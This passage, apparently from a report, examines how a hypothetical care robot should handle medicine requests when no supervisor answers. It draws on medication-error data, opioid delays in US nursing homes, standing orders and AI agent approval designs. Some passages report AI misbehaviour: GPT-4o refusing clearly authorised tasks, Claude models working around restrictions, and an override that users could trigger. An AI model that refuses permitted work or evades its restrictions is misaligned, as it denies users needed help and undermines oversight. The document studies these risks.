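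The fourfold difference in the counts doesn't measure how much more dangerous it is to give insulin than to withhold it, because the counts don't include how many doses patients received or missed, and some cases of low blood sugar come from missed meals. Withholding insulin is particularly risky in type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes none of its own. HSSIB's *Persistent risks to safe insulin care in hospitals* estimates that about one in 25 hospital patients with type 1 diabetes develops ketoacidosis because staff omit their insulin or give too little.

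### Deaths from missed and wrong doses

*Medication administration errors and mortality*, by Härkänen, Vehviläinen-Julkunen and colleagues, draws on 517,384 incidents that staff in acute hospitals in England and Wales reported between 2007 and 2016, and analyses the 229 that the reports described as causing death. Omitted medicines were the largest category, with 72 deaths (31%), while a wrong or unclear dose accounted for 24 (10.5%).

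The database records more deaths from mistakes in giving a medicine (89) than from omissions (72). Omissions look about three times as deadly as wrong doses because the database splits these mistakes into many categories, and wrong doses account for only 24 of the 89 deaths. Wrong drugs account for 16, wrong frequencies for 13, wrong quantities for 13 and wrong routes for eight. The other 15 patients received a drug that they were allergic to, that was unsuitable for them or that was meant for somebody else.

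The balance also depends on the drug. For heart and circulation drugs, which include those that prevent blood clots, omissions caused 18 of 46 deaths and wrong doses caused six. For drugs that act on the nervous system, the most common error was a wrong or unclear dose, which accounted for four of 23 deaths. Nine of the 23 involved opioids, which are strong painkillers such as morphine, and three involved the sedatives midazolam or lorazepam. This fits the pharmacology, since a patient who goes without morphine may suffer badly but is less likely to die than one who gets far too much.

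None of the reports names paracetamol, although 42% name no drug at all. Duplicate doses, the error Rob is most likely to make if a relative has already given a tablet, have no separate category. They may have caused some of the 13 deaths from a wrong dosing frequency.

These numbers are small and come from voluntary reports. Nobody can calculate a risk per dose from them without knowing how many doses patients received correctly. They also come from hospitals, where staff are much more likely to notice an overdose in time than anyone would be in Rob's case.

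### American nursing homes and the wait for opioids

In 2009 and 2010, nursing home residents in the United States waited in pain for opioids that a doctor had ordered and that were sometimes already in the building. This is probably the closest human precedent for Rob's case, because a carer at the bedside had a good idea of what the patient needed but lacked the required authorisation from somebody else.

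Nursing homes had long handled medication orders much as hospitals do. A doctor would phone a nurse with the order, and the nurse would write it on the patient's chart and fax it to the pharmacy. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices controlled drugs, did not accept these faxes as prescriptions because they generally lacked the doctor's signature and the quantity. In 2009 it began to enforce the rules more strictly, first in Ohio and then in Wisconsin and Virginia, and nurses could no longer relay doctors' orders this way.

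In *Statement of Michael T. Schanke*, Schanke (2010) told a Senate committee about a resident of the nursing home he ran in Wisconsin. The 88-year-old woman arrived on a Thursday after spinal surgery. Her doctor had prescribed a fentanyl patch and 30 tablets of Percocet, which combines the opioid oxycodone with paracetamol. On Saturday the nurses saw that the tablets would run out the next day and called her doctor. They called him and the pharmacy several more times over the weekend, but could not confirm that a new prescription had arrived.

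By Monday morning, her pain had reached nine or ten out of ten. An emergency kit in the building contained Percocet, but the staff believed they could not lawfully use it. An ambulance took her to hospital just before noon, at about the time the prescription reached the pharmacy. The wait had led to much more drastic treatment than the tablet she was waiting for. The hospital sedated her completely and gave her an epidural, and she returned three days later.

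Schanke added in his spoken testimony (Senate Special Committee on Aging, *The War on Drugs Meets the War on Pain*, 2010) that staff did use some medicine from the kit on Sunday night. He did not say which drug, so it is unclear how long she went without any extra relief.

In Schanke's other case, a resident developed severe nerve pain. A doctor spoke to the nurse within 48 minutes and ordered a painkiller, but the written prescription was invalid because it left out the number of pills. By then the doctor had moved on to other work. The resident waited two hours in all, and Schanke blamed the paperwork for one of those hours.

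A survey suggests that such delays were common. The Quality Care Coalition for Patients in Pain, which a society of pharmacists had set up to campaign against the DEA's restrictions, questioned nearly 900 doctors, nurses and pharmacists in autumn 2009. Across the country, 65% reported that the rules were delaying treatment, and in Ohio 86% did. Of those who described the length of the delays, 40% reported up to one day, another 40% up to two days, and 12% two days or more. One respondent reported that 14 hospice patients had waited between eight and 24 hours.

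The coalition was lobbying for a change in the rules, and its respondents reported their own impressions. The survey didn't count all the patients who needed opioids or measure how long they had waited before the crackdown. It is good evidence that serious delays happened in many places, but not of how often.

The DEA had reasons for its rules. Rannazzisi (2010), a DEA official, told the same committee in *Statement of Joseph Rannazzisi* that investigators had found nurses ordering opioids without any prescriber's knowledge. Some pharmacies that received these prescriptions had then looked for doctors to sign them, whether or not those doctors had authorised the drugs or were treating the patients. He also pointed out that the rules already allowed for emergencies. A doctor could telephone the pharmacy, which would allow a nurse to open the emergency kit, and send the written prescription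 within seven days. A call from the doctor might therefore have spared Schanke's first patient the trip to hospital, but the nurses couldn't make that call on the doctor's behalf.

The rules loosened somewhat during 2010. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* describes a rule that took effect in June and let doctors prescribe controlled drugs electronically. In October, the agency's *Role of Authorized Agents in Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacies* (2010) set out who could relay a prescription. According to Drug Topics, the agency now recognised nursing-home nurses as agents of the prescriber for drugs in Schedules III to V of the federal list. But fentanyl, morphine and Percocet are in Schedule II, so recognising nurses as agents would probably not have helped Schanke's first patient.

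The North Dakota Board of Pharmacy's *Designating Agent of Practioner for Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacy* explains that the doctor and the nurse had to take deliberate steps to set up an agency relationship. Advance Senior Care's *Agents of the Prescriber* quotes the DEA's view that its regulations on agents "generally have not changed". MDedge's *Senate Probes DEA Action in Nursing Homes* reported that a DEA official agreed to consider a new registration category for nursing homes.

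The precedent supports Rob less than it appears to, because in both of Schanke's cases a doctor had decided that the patient should have the drug, and only a valid prescription was missing. Rob's supervisor has made no decision about this dose. The delays are a good reason to let a carer act on a clinician's existing decision, but the orders that nurses placed without a doctor count against letting the carer decide alone.

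There is less evidence on what untreated pain does to older people over time. Ross Brickley, a pharmacist who spoke for the coalition, told the committee that 45% to 80% of nursing-home patients have pain that contributes to disability and a poorer quality of life. The figure comes from a 1995 article and doesn't separate the effects of pain from those of the underlying illness. Respondents to the coalition's survey reported that delays in pain relief slowed patients' rehabilitation after surgery.

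The chance that a nursing-home resident receives any opioid has fallen from 48% to 33.5%, according to UCSF's *How Nursing Home Residents Got Caught in the Opioid Backlash* (2025). Some of the earlier prescriptions may have been unnecessary, so the fall doesn't prove that more residents are in pain. But Black, Hispanic, Asian and Native American residents were less likely than white residents to receive higher doses, regardless of how much pain they were in. Caution about opioids may therefore leave some groups in more pain than others.

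### When acting is better than waiting

A simple calculation can combine the two harms. Suppose that a wrong dose of a strong opioid does 1,000 units of harm on average, and that another hour of severe pain does 2. These numbers, like all those below, are illustrative. If *p* is the chance that the dose is wrong, the expected harm of giving it is 1,000 × *p*. Acting is better than waiting if:

1,000 × *p* < 2, or *p* < 0.002

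The chance of error must therefore be below 1 in 500. In general, it must be below the harm of waiting divided by the harm of a wrong dose, so the answer changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Harm of waiting | Harm of a wrong dose | Acting is better if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain, opioid, help one hour away | 2 | 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| The same, but help is ten hours away | 20 | 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
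| The same as the first, but the pain is mild | 0.2 | 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same as the first, but the drug is paracetamol | 2 | 20 | 1 in 10 |

Someone who thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it can give more weight to harm the robot causes. If that harm counts three times as much as harm the robot allows, the limit in the first row falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,500. This makes the robot more cautious without forbidding it to act.

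The comparison should count only the harm of further waiting, because a tablet can't undo the pain a patient has already suffered, however terrible. The wait so far matters indirectly, since a supervisor who has been silent for three hours may well stay silent for several more.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor would catch every wrong dose. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the robot's proposed doses is wrong and the supervisor catches 80% of those. Skipping the supervisor then adds 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 8 units of expected harm, which is more than the 2 from an hour's wait, so the robot should wait. If the supervisor catches only 10%, skipping the check adds just 1 unit, and acting is slightly better than waiting. But the expected harm from wrong doses is then 9 units with the supervisor and 10 without, so a robot that makes this many mistakes shouldn't be giving opioids under such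 a supervisor.

### Why the robot's estimate of its own errors is the weak input

People can settle two of the three inputs in advance. A clinician can judge how much harm a wrong dose would do to this patient, and the patient can say how much they mind the pain. But the chance of error depends on what has happened that morning, so the robot has to estimate it at the bedside, when nobody is available to check the estimate.

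Suppose Rob puts the chance that an opioid dose is wrong at 1 in 1,000. This is half the limit for a one-hour wait, so acting seems justified. But the estimate assumes that the record of earlier doses is complete. If there is a 1% chance that somebody gave a dose without recording it, and another dose would then be wrong half the time, the true chance of error is:

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599

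That is about 1 in 167. The expected harm of acting is now about 6, three times the harm of waiting. Rob may have read the record correctly and still be wrong, because the record itself contains the mistake.

Staff treating the man with Parkinson's made a mistake of this kind. His son and his GP's summary record gave different doses. The staff trusted the record, which was wrong. They couldn't check with the GP or the Parkinson's team because both were closed, and HSSIB found that nobody tried again once the dose was in the hospital's system. A robot might well make the same choice, since an official record looks more reliable than a relative's memory. It should instead treat the disagreement as a sign that it is more likely to be wrong.

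Rob can't learn its error rate from experience in one home, either. With one dose a day and an error rate of 1 in 500, it would make a mistake about once every 16 months. It might not notice the mistake, because a patient can sleep off a double dose without anyone realising. If Rob counts only the errors it notices, its estimate will be too low.

A robot's average record may also overstate its reliability on the morning after a very bad night, when the patient is more likely than usual to have a new illness or to have taken something from the bathroom cabinet. A robot that is right 999 times in 1,000 on ordinary mornings could be wrong much more often after such a night.

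One precaution is to check whether acting would still be better if the robot's estimate were ten times too low. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would become 1 in 100, which, for a one-hour wait in severe pain, is still well below the limit of 1 in 10 for paracetamol but far above the limit of 1 in 500 for the opioid. Giving paracetamol can therefore be justified even if the robot's reliability has been badly misjudged, but the case for giving the opioid depends on a number that Rob is badly placed to know.

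### Five medicines compared

The table below assumes that a doctor has prescribed the medicine and that help is five hours away. For the first four medicines, the patient needs a dose, and the danger is that Rob gives too much.

Adrenaline needs a different calculation because the likely error is that the patient isn't having a severe allergic reaction, in which case waiting would do no harm from one. Let *p* be the probability of that error. If waiting during a real reaction does 1,000 units of harm and an unnecessary injection does 50, injecting is better when 50 × *p* < 1,000 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 95%.

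| Medicine | Harm of delay | Harm of error | Illustrative units (delay, error) | Acting is better if the chance of error is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol for an ordinary ache | More discomfort, rarely lasting harm | Little from one extra dose; liver damage from repeated ones | 2, 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Morphine for severe pain | Hours of agony, perhaps a trip to hospital | Slow breathing, possibly death | 10, 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
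| Levodopa for Parkinson's disease | Stiffness, trouble moving and swallowing | Involuntary movements, confusion, falls | 40, 200 | 1 in 5 |
| Insulin for type 1 diabetes | High blood sugar, possibly ketoacidosis | Low blood sugar, possibly coma or death | 20, 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction | Possibly death within minutes | A racing heart, dangerous for some heart patients | 1,000, 50 | 95 in 100 |

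## Permission given in advance and what the robot does meanwhile

Before the patient is in pain, a clinician has time to check records, ask questions, and compare the harm of waiting with the harm of a wrong dose. If the clinician then writes down what the robot may do, the robot has instructions to follow when nobody answers. Nurses and relatives have worked from such instructions for decades, which is a large part of why they rarely face Rob's choice.

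### As-needed prescriptions

With an as-needed prescription, the prescriber decides once that the drug suits the patient and sets the maximum amount. The patient then decides when the pain is bad enough to take it, and nobody has to approve each dose. The Electronic Medicines Compendium's *Paracetamol 500mg Tablets*, the British product information, allows an adult one or two tablets every four to six hours, up to four doses in 24 hours.

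The limits protect only the patients they suit. NHS Frimley's *Paracetamol… is 1g four times a day suitable for all adults?* (2025) warns of deaths among patients who weighed less than 50 kg and were prescribed 1 g four times a day, the usual adult maximum. It recommends half that dose for anyone who weighs 40 kg or less. However, the British Association for the Study of the Liver's *Paracetamol Position Statement* (2022) found insufficient evidence that low weight by itself raises the risk of liver failure from tablets, though it still recommends regular reviews for light or frail patients. Somebody who rarely leaves bed can lose weight without anyone noticing, so a limit set last year may now be too high.

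Patients may also get medicines sooner if they don't have to ask. In the audit of British emergency departments, patients who took their own medicines got them sooner, but the audit covered scheduled medicines, so it is only a rough guide to painkillers at home.

Rob works outside visit times, and for home care, CQC expects the care plan to describe how staff will manage as-needed medicines during those hours, perhaps with the family's help.

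### Standing orders

A standing order allows staff to give a medicine that nobody has prescribed for the particular patient. South Eastern Sydney Local Health District's protocol *Paracetamol (oral or rectal) for mild to moderate pain or fever*, last revised in August 2025, allows a registered nurse to give an adult a single dose of 500 to 1,000 mg without a prescriber's order. The nurse first checks that the patient has had no paracetamol in the past four hours and is not due any in the next four. If the patient needs more than two doses in 24 hours, a prescriber has to take over.

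New Zealand's *Medicines (Standing Order) Regulations 2002* require a standing order to specify the circumstances in which it applies, the medicines, the reasons for giving them, the dose or dose range, the contraindications (conditions that rule a medicine out), the method of administration and the paperwork. The order must also state whether the issuer has to countersign the treatment afterwards and, if so, how soon.

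Studies in emergency departments have generally found that patients get their first painkiller sooner when nurses may start it themselves. Many of these studies compare a single hospital before and after it allowed this, so other improvements may explain part of the gain.

A robot couldn't use a standing order of this kind. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Standing Order Guidelines* (2012) restrict them to people who work in a health service and are trained to judge whether the order fits the patient. Delegation law has no obvious place for a robot either. Rob's order would have to be narrower, replacing only the supervisor's approval of each dose of a medicine already prescribed.

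### Medicines placed in the home for dying patients

In Britain, many people dying at home have a box of unused injectable medicines, typically morphine for pain and breathlessness, along with drugs for sickness, agitation and noisy breathing. The doctor prescribes them before the symptoms appear so that a nurse who arrives at three in the morning doesn't have to find an open pharmacy.

The box makes the drug available sooner but usually doesn't bring the nurse any sooner, so some services train relatives to give the injections. Most research on the boxes is about what clinicians and families think of them. Many find them reassuring and believe they prevent trips to hospital, but few studies have measured whether pain ends sooner.

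Staff need the authority to give a drug as well as a supply of it. The nursing-home resident in Wisconsin went to hospital although the emergency kit held the painkiller she needed, because staff believed they could not lawfully open it. For emergency medicines, Kirklees Council requires its care services to have a support plan that describes their use, trained staff, and advance consent signed by the person or their legal representative. Rob's patient could likewise agree in advance to a tablet that nobody had checked that morning.

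### Patient-controlled pain pumps

Hospitals already let a machine give morphine without a nurse approving each dose. In patient-controlled analgesia, the patient presses a button and a pump delivers a small dose into a vein. During the lockout interval that follows, further presses do nothing. Many pumps also limit the total dose over a longer period.

The pump is typically set to give 1 mg per press with a five-minute lockout, which allows at most 12 mg an hour. If it also has a ceiling of 30 mg in four hours, a patient who pressed at every opportunity would reach the ceiling after 2 hours and 25 minutes. The pump would then give nothing until four hours after the first dose.

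Another safeguard is that a patient who has had too much morphine usually becomes drowsy and stops pressing the button. This fails if a visitor presses the button out of kindness while the patient sleeps, which is why hospitals warn families not to press it. A robot that gives morphine because it detects pain in a sleeping patient's face would bypass the safeguard in the same way. Tablets also weaken the safeguard because they can take about an hour to have their full effect, so a patient might ask for a second dose before the first has made them sleepy.

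In trials of pain relief after surgery, patients with a pump have generally reported somewhat less pain and more satisfaction than patients who had to ask a nurse for injections. They also tended to use slightly more opioid and to itch more. These patients were in hospital, where nurses checked their breathing and could treat an overdose.

The pump's limits also depend on somebody loading it correctly. If the solution is five times as strong as the setting, each press gives 5 mg instead of 1 mg, and the pump stops after giving 150 mg while recording only 30 mg. Rob could make a similar mistake by counting tablets instead of milligrams. Paracetamol tablets usually contain 500 mg, but there are slow-release tablets of 665 mg, so two of those contain 1,330 mg instead of 1,000 mg.

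### An order for paracetamol

Scheutz and Malle don't specify the drug or the patient's weight. Suppose the drug is paracetamol, a doctor has prescribed it as needed for long-standing back pain, and the patient weighs 60 kg and has a healthy liver and kidneys.

Even then, official limits on the daily dose of paracetamol differ. South Eastern Sydney Local Health District's nurse protocol sets the maximum at 60 mg per kilogram or 4,000 mg, whichever is less, which for this patient is 3,600 mg. The same district's *Medicine Guideline for the Safe Use of Paracetamol* (2024) allows anyone over 50 kg four doses of 1,000 mg a day, but recommends less for frail older people. A New Zealand clinic order, *Pain Relief mild to moderate Standing Order*, suggests that three doses a day may be enough for them. A nurse can work with differing limits, but a robot needs one number, and the order below uses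 3,000 mg.

| Part of the order | Instruction to Rob |
|---|---|
| Medicine | Ordinary 500 mg paracetamol tablets, by mouth, from Rob's locked store |
| Reason | The patient asks for relief of their usual back pain |
| When it applies | Nobody with authority has decided for 15 minutes, and the supervisor has not refused |
| Dose | Two tablets (1,000 mg) |
| Interval | At least six hours since any paracetamol, and none due in the next four |
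| Rob's own limit | Two doses in 24 hours; after that, a clinician must decide |
| Daily maximum | 3,000 mg in any 24 hours from all sources, including this dose |
| Exclusions | Allergy to paracetamol; liver or kidney disease; weight below 50 kg; heavy drinking; vomiting or not eating; confusion or unusual drowsiness; trouble swallowing |
| Checks | Ask what the patient has taken and when; compare the answer with the log and the number of tablets left; ask whether the pain is new or different |
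| After the dose | Ask about the pain after 30 and 60 minutes; keep calling |
| Report | Reason, dose, time, failed calls and effect, to the supervisor and anyone else who gives the patient medicine |
| Expiry | After 28 days, or sooner if the patient's weight, health or medicines change |

The 15 minutes, the 28 days and Rob's choice of a six-hour gap are illustrative. The usual minimum gap is four hours, and NHS Frimley reserves six for severe kidney impairment. The longer gap gives some protection if the last blood test is out of date. But a patient who took tablets at two in the morning must then wait until eight, so a clinician might prefer four hours for someone whose kidneys are known to be healthy.

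The limit of two doses leaves a margin for one dose missing from the log. If Rob gives 2,000 mg and a relative gives another 1,000 mg without telling anyone, the total is 3,000 mg, still below the stricter Sydney maximum. A second unrecorded dose would bring it to 4,000 mg, which is too much for this patient under that protocol.

A fixed expiry date matters more for a robot than for a nurse. Under the New Zealand Ministry of Health's guidelines, a standing order needs replacing if its issuer leaves the organisation or goes on extended leave. A nurse would probably hear that the doctor had retired, but Rob would keep using the order until it expired.

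The hardest part of the order to write is the reason for giving the dose. The Sydney protocol covers only mild to moderate pain, and staff must report new or worsening pain so that a doctor can investigate. Rob's patient is in excruciating pain. An order that excluded severe pain would not cover the patient in the 2014 case. If the order only allowed the tablets, Rob might stop seeking help when the patient needed a doctor. It seems better to allow the dose for severe pain of the patient's usual kind and require Rob to keep seeking help. The order would not cover new pain or pain in a new place. A clinician would have to knowingly accept this departure from the protocol. Paracetamol may well be too weak to help.

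Rob also has to follow the order correctly. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) ran seven language models as agents through 144 simulated office and computing tasks. In 120 of them, the agent lacked a detail, a confirmation or an approval and should have paused. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything needed and the agent should have gone ahead. GPT-4o completed 19 of those 24 with no special instructions. When given a written instruction to pause if something was missing, it completed only one, because it kept refusing despite clear authorisation.

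A robot might ignore its standing order in the same way. Some of the other models improved with the instruction, and newer models may do better. Putting the checks in separate software that intercepted each action was more dependable. With this software, GPT-4o completed 22 of the 24 authorised tasks and blocked 108 of the 120 hazardous ones. Rob's dose limits belong in similar software, so that a patient can't get around them by persuading the language model.

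### Why the same order fails for morphine

No standard dose of morphine suits everyone, so the paracetamol table can't be adapted for morphine just by changing the drug name and the numbers. A common rule for patients who take morphine regularly sets each extra dose at a tenth to a sixth of their daily total. For someone on 240 mg a day, that is 24 to 40 mg, enough to kill a frail person who has never taken an opioid.

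Morphine also leaves no margin for an unrecorded dose. Rob can give a useful amount of paracetamol and still leave room for tablets a relative may have given, but a dose of morphine small enough to be safe on top of an unknown earlier dose may be too small to relieve the pain.

Most of the checks for paracetamol are about the patient's recent history, such as what they took and when. For morphine, it is just as important to check how fast the patient is breathing and how easily they wake. Somebody must check both again after the dose and be able to bring naloxone. A robot with a suitable sensor could count breaths, but if the supervisor can't be reached, there may be nobody to respond to a bad reading.

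Opioid orders written for human staff involve additional people. South Eastern Sydney Local Health District's guideline requires a second person to check them, and two programs reading the same incomplete log would not be an adequate substitute for that check. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *Paracetamol 500mg Codeine 8mg NDEC Standing Order* covers tablets with a small amount of codeine, a weak opioid, and requires a medical officer to check and countersign the record within 24 hours. Countersigning can reveal that a nurse gives codeine too readily, but it comes too late to stop a dose of morphine that kills within hours.

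A workable morphine order would need at least these additions:

- The patient already takes morphine regularly, and a clinician has set the extra dose for them.
- The morphine is in a locked store and is the only supply in the home.
- The patient asks for the dose while fully awake.
- Rob measures breathing before the dose and for several hours after it.
- A person with naloxone is in the house, or has just confirmed that they can get there quickly.

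The last condition will rarely hold when nobody answers the phone, so this order would usually forbid the dose in the situation Rob needs it for. A dying patient may reasonably accept more risk, and with that patient's agreement, a clinician might permit one small dose without anyone nearby. That judgement would apply only to that patient, so a manufacturer couldn't build it into every robot.

### Three defaults when time runs out

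Suppose the 15 minutes have passed and nobody has decided. Rob can refuse the dose, give it, or take the request to another authority.

| Default | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Rob can't cause an overdose | The patient goes on suffering or gets worse |
| Act | The patient gets relief without a connection | Nobody catches an error in the log or in Rob's reading of the patient |
| Move to another authority | A person still decides | The next person may be unreachable or not entitled to decide |

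Taking the request to someone else is clearly the best of the three options while somebody suitable is left to ask. But the list of contacts is finite, and Rob can't reach anyone on it if the connection is dead. Rob therefore also needs a final default, which should depend on the medicine. It should act on a request for paracetamol within the order, but refuse a request for morphine without the extra safeguards and summon emergency help.

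If a patient with a prescribed adrenaline pen has a severe allergic reaction, an order given in advance should let a suitable robot use the pen at once, without waiting for any deadline to pass, and call an ambulance at the same time. Patients take levodopa and insulin on a schedule, so the clinician can approve the regular doses in advance and state which readings, symptoms or events cancel that approval. For mealtime insulin, a missed meal would cancel it.

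The final default should never depend on how many times Rob has called, because repeated unanswered calls don't make the tablets any safer.

### Why software agents hold or stop

AI agents for offices also have to handle requests that nobody approves, and several 2026 designs require them to treat those requests as refused. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification, requires that deferred actions be denied by default when they time out, and prohibits going ahead just because the time has passed. In *Right to History* (2026), a request that times out counts as rejected.

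Other designs wait for an answer. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) examines harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools. Four of the five tested wait for approval with no time limit. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that escalates a decision stays suspended until the higher authority responds.

A few papers leave the choice to the organisation. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) lets the organisation choose between ending the task and holding it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) gives each approval a deadline, after which the system follows the safe default defined in the policy. A care company could define that default as calling the next clinician, which would suit Rob much better than a hold.

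These choices make sense for the work the designers had in mind. If an agent wants to delete a database and nobody replies, the database stays intact and the software can resume the task later. The main drawback is delay. But a patient can get worse while a dose is on hold. Denying the dose prevents any harm the robot might cause by giving it, but doesn't stop the patient's condition from worsening.

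Some ideas in the software designs would help the patient. *CAGE-1* (2026) lists several responses to missing authority, including narrowing the action and escalating. Rob might narrow the action by giving one tablet instead of two, if the order allowed it. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent waiting for approval can inform the user, plan alternatives or get on with other tasks. Rob could likewise hold back the tablet but still fetch a pillow and ring the daughter.

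A held request can also be out of date by the time it is approved. Suppose Rob asks for approval at seven, the daughter gives her father two tablets at nine, and the nurse taps "approve" at ten. Under *Agent-First Tool API*, the system resumes from the exact point where it stopped, with the original details, which would be dangerous here. *Right to History* sends an approved action through its checks again, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime. Rob should likewise recheck the dose log, and should ask the patient again in case the daughter didn't record the tablets.

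The log should also record an unanswered request separately from a refusal. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, stopping the agent withdraws its open requests, which are reported to the model as withdrawn rather than refused. Without that distinction, Rob might tell the patient that the nurse said no, or act for the rest of the day as if the nurse had refused.

### A fall-back sequence

The rules sketched earlier for Rob delay other relief for five minutes, which is hard to justify because Rob doesn't need approval to offer something like a pillow. It would be better for Rob to start comforting the patient and call for help at the same time. The times below are again illustrative.

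| Time | What Rob does |
|---|---|
| 7:00 | Asks where the pain is, whether it is new and what the patient has taken. Calls the supervisor. Offers a change of position, a pillow, a drink or music |
| 7:05 | Calls a second clinician who may approve the dose, and rings the daughter |
| 7:08 | Tries another channel, such as the mobile network, a text message or the patient's alarm pendant |
| 7:10 | Calls a pharmacist or the out-of-hours medical line |
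| 7:15 | Applies the stored order. If the order forbids a dose and the pain is still severe, calls the emergency service |
| 7:45 | Asks whether the tablets have begun to work |
| 8:15 | If the pain is still severe, calls the emergency service |

Signs of an emergency override this timetable. If the patient has chest pain, trouble breathing, sudden weakness or a bad fall, Rob should call the emergency service first.

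In human care too, South Eastern Sydney Local Health District advises clinicians to consider non-drug comfort before paracetamol. But a hot pack can burn someone with poor feeling in their skin. Non-drug comfort also shouldn't be used to put the patient off. If somebody in agony declines a new position, Rob shouldn't work through the remaining comforts before making a call.

Each contact can do something different. The daughter can't approve a dose under Rob's rule, but she may know about the six o'clock tablets, and she can drive over. A pharmacist can say whether the dose is safe with the patient's other medicines. Whether that counts as permission depends on the rule, which should name the pharmacist if it is meant to count. Many pharmacies are closed at 7:10, and an out-of-hours line may then be the only way to reach a doctor.

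The two follow-up times are based on how quickly paracetamol works. The Sydney protocol puts the start of pain relief at about 30 minutes after swallowing, and NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults* puts it at up to an hour. If the tablets haven't helped by 8:15, they probably won't, and more tablets would break the order. The emergency service may take hours to arrive, so Rob should keep trying to reach the others after calling it.

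If every connection is down, Rob cannot carry out most of the sequence. It can still comfort the patient, apply the order if it is stored on the robot, and sound an alarm that a neighbour might hear. It can also bring the patient their own phone, which may be on a different network. In the 2014 case, these may be Rob's only options, and the stored order is then the only way to get the patient a painkiller.

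Rob should keep the patient informed throughout. It might say, "I've called the nurse twice and she hasn't answered. I'm calling your daughter now, and I'll tell you at quarter past seven whether I can give you the tablets." A definite time is probably easier to bear than "soon". Rob must not say that help is coming until a person has confirmed it. It should also ask the patient if there is anyone else to call.

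Rob's log should record separately when somebody acknowledges a call and when a competent person takes over. Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring both in agents that hand work to people, along with what the agent does during the delay. If Rob calls at 7:00 and a nurse opens the message at 7:02 but first looks at the request at 7:50, the call was acknowledged within two minutes but the patient waited 50.

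### Whether the robot should have a last-resort override

Orders given in advance can't cover every situation. A paracetamol order may have expired at midnight, though the doctor meant to renew it today. A patient may have a severe allergic reaction when the adrenaline pen in the drawer belongs to the daughter. A robot with an override, like the one Scheutz and Malle built into DIARC, could act in such cases if it judged that doing nothing would be worse.

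Supporters of an override can point out that few people would blame a carer for using the daughter's pen to save a life, while many would blame one who waited for a prescription. Rules exist to protect patients, so following one while the patient dies seems to defeat its purpose. The case is stronger if the robot's medical judgement is as good as a doctor's, which it may soon be on some tasks. The override is meant for emergencies nobody has imagined, since nobody can write an order for those in advance.

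Emergencies that justify an override are rare, so most apparent emergencies will be false alarms. Suppose Rob lacks permission 10,000 times and an override would be right in one of those cases. If Rob has a 95% chance of recognising that case and wrongly sees an emergency in 1% of the others, it will override its rules about 101 times and be right about once. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten wrong overrides for every right one.

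How much this matters depends on the drug. With the earlier illustrative figures for adrenaline, injecting is better unless more than 95% of the injections are unnecessary. A robot with the higher false-alarm rate should therefore not inject, since about 99% of its injections would be unnecessary, but one with the lower rate should, since the figure would be about 91%. Neither robot would be nearly reliable enough to give morphine.

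The false alarms would also be systematic. If Rob mistakenly judges the patient's pain to be unbearable, the same mistake makes the override look justified. The override would then remove the supervisor's check just when Rob is most confident. A visitor who wanted the morphine could also learn what to say to trigger the override.

An AI system may also learn to find exceptions too easily. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. If a robot had general permission to break rules for a good enough reason, that behaviour would be harder to recognise as a fault, because the robot could nearly always give a reason.

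An override can also weaken the rest of the system. If Rob gives the tablets whenever the nurse doesn't answer, the company has less reason to employ a second nurse or install a second connection.

It is better to turn every foreseeable override into an order than to give the robot a general power to make exceptions. Foreseeable cases include a patient needing their own adrenaline pen and severe pain while the connection is down. Separate software can enforce these orders, and the patient can agree to them beforehand. However, a patient may someday suffer or die in a situation that nobody foresaw, even though the robot judged it correctly and had the right drug within reach. The argument for accepting that risk depends on how often the robot would be wrong, so it would weaken if robots became much better at recognising emergencies.

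The expired order needs a less drastic solution than an override. Its issuer could set it to end at midday on a working day and have the robot ask for a renewal a week before. The issuer could also allow a two-day grace period, during which the order remains valid if the patient's weight, health and medicines haven't changed.

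## Testing, safety cases and responsibility

The stored order and the fall-back sequence protect Rob's patient only if Rob carries them out correctly when nobody is watching. A developer has to show that it will before it goes into anyone's home. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of the work concentrates on physical safety, including avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Passing collision tests would not show that Rob can avoid giving the same dose twice.

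*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) points out that a home robot can put lives at risk by giving medicine incorrectly or by failing to raise the alarm. Developers therefore have to look for dangerous omissions as carefully as for dangerous actions.

### Finding unsafe acts with STPA

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that can arise even when every part of a system works. Many older methods start from a broken part and trace the consequences. An analyst using them would find a snapped cable in Rob's gripper, but could easily miss a case where the robot, the network and the nurse's phone all work and the nurse approves tablets that the daughter has already given.

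The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which harms to prevent, and draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. The supervisor controls Rob by giving or refusing permission. Rob controls the medicine store, and gets its feedback from the patient's answers, the dose log and the tablets left.
2. For each command, list the ways in which it could be unsafe.
3. Look for causes, such as missing feedback or a false belief about what has happened.
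4. Write a requirement that deals with each cause, in a form that somebody can test.

For the command "give medicine", the second and third steps might produce this:

| Unsafe act | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Given when unsafe | Rob gives paracetamol for a pain that is new and needs a doctor | It asks how bad the pain is but not where it is |
| Not given when needed | The order allows the tablets, but Rob withholds them | The software treats an open request as a refusal |
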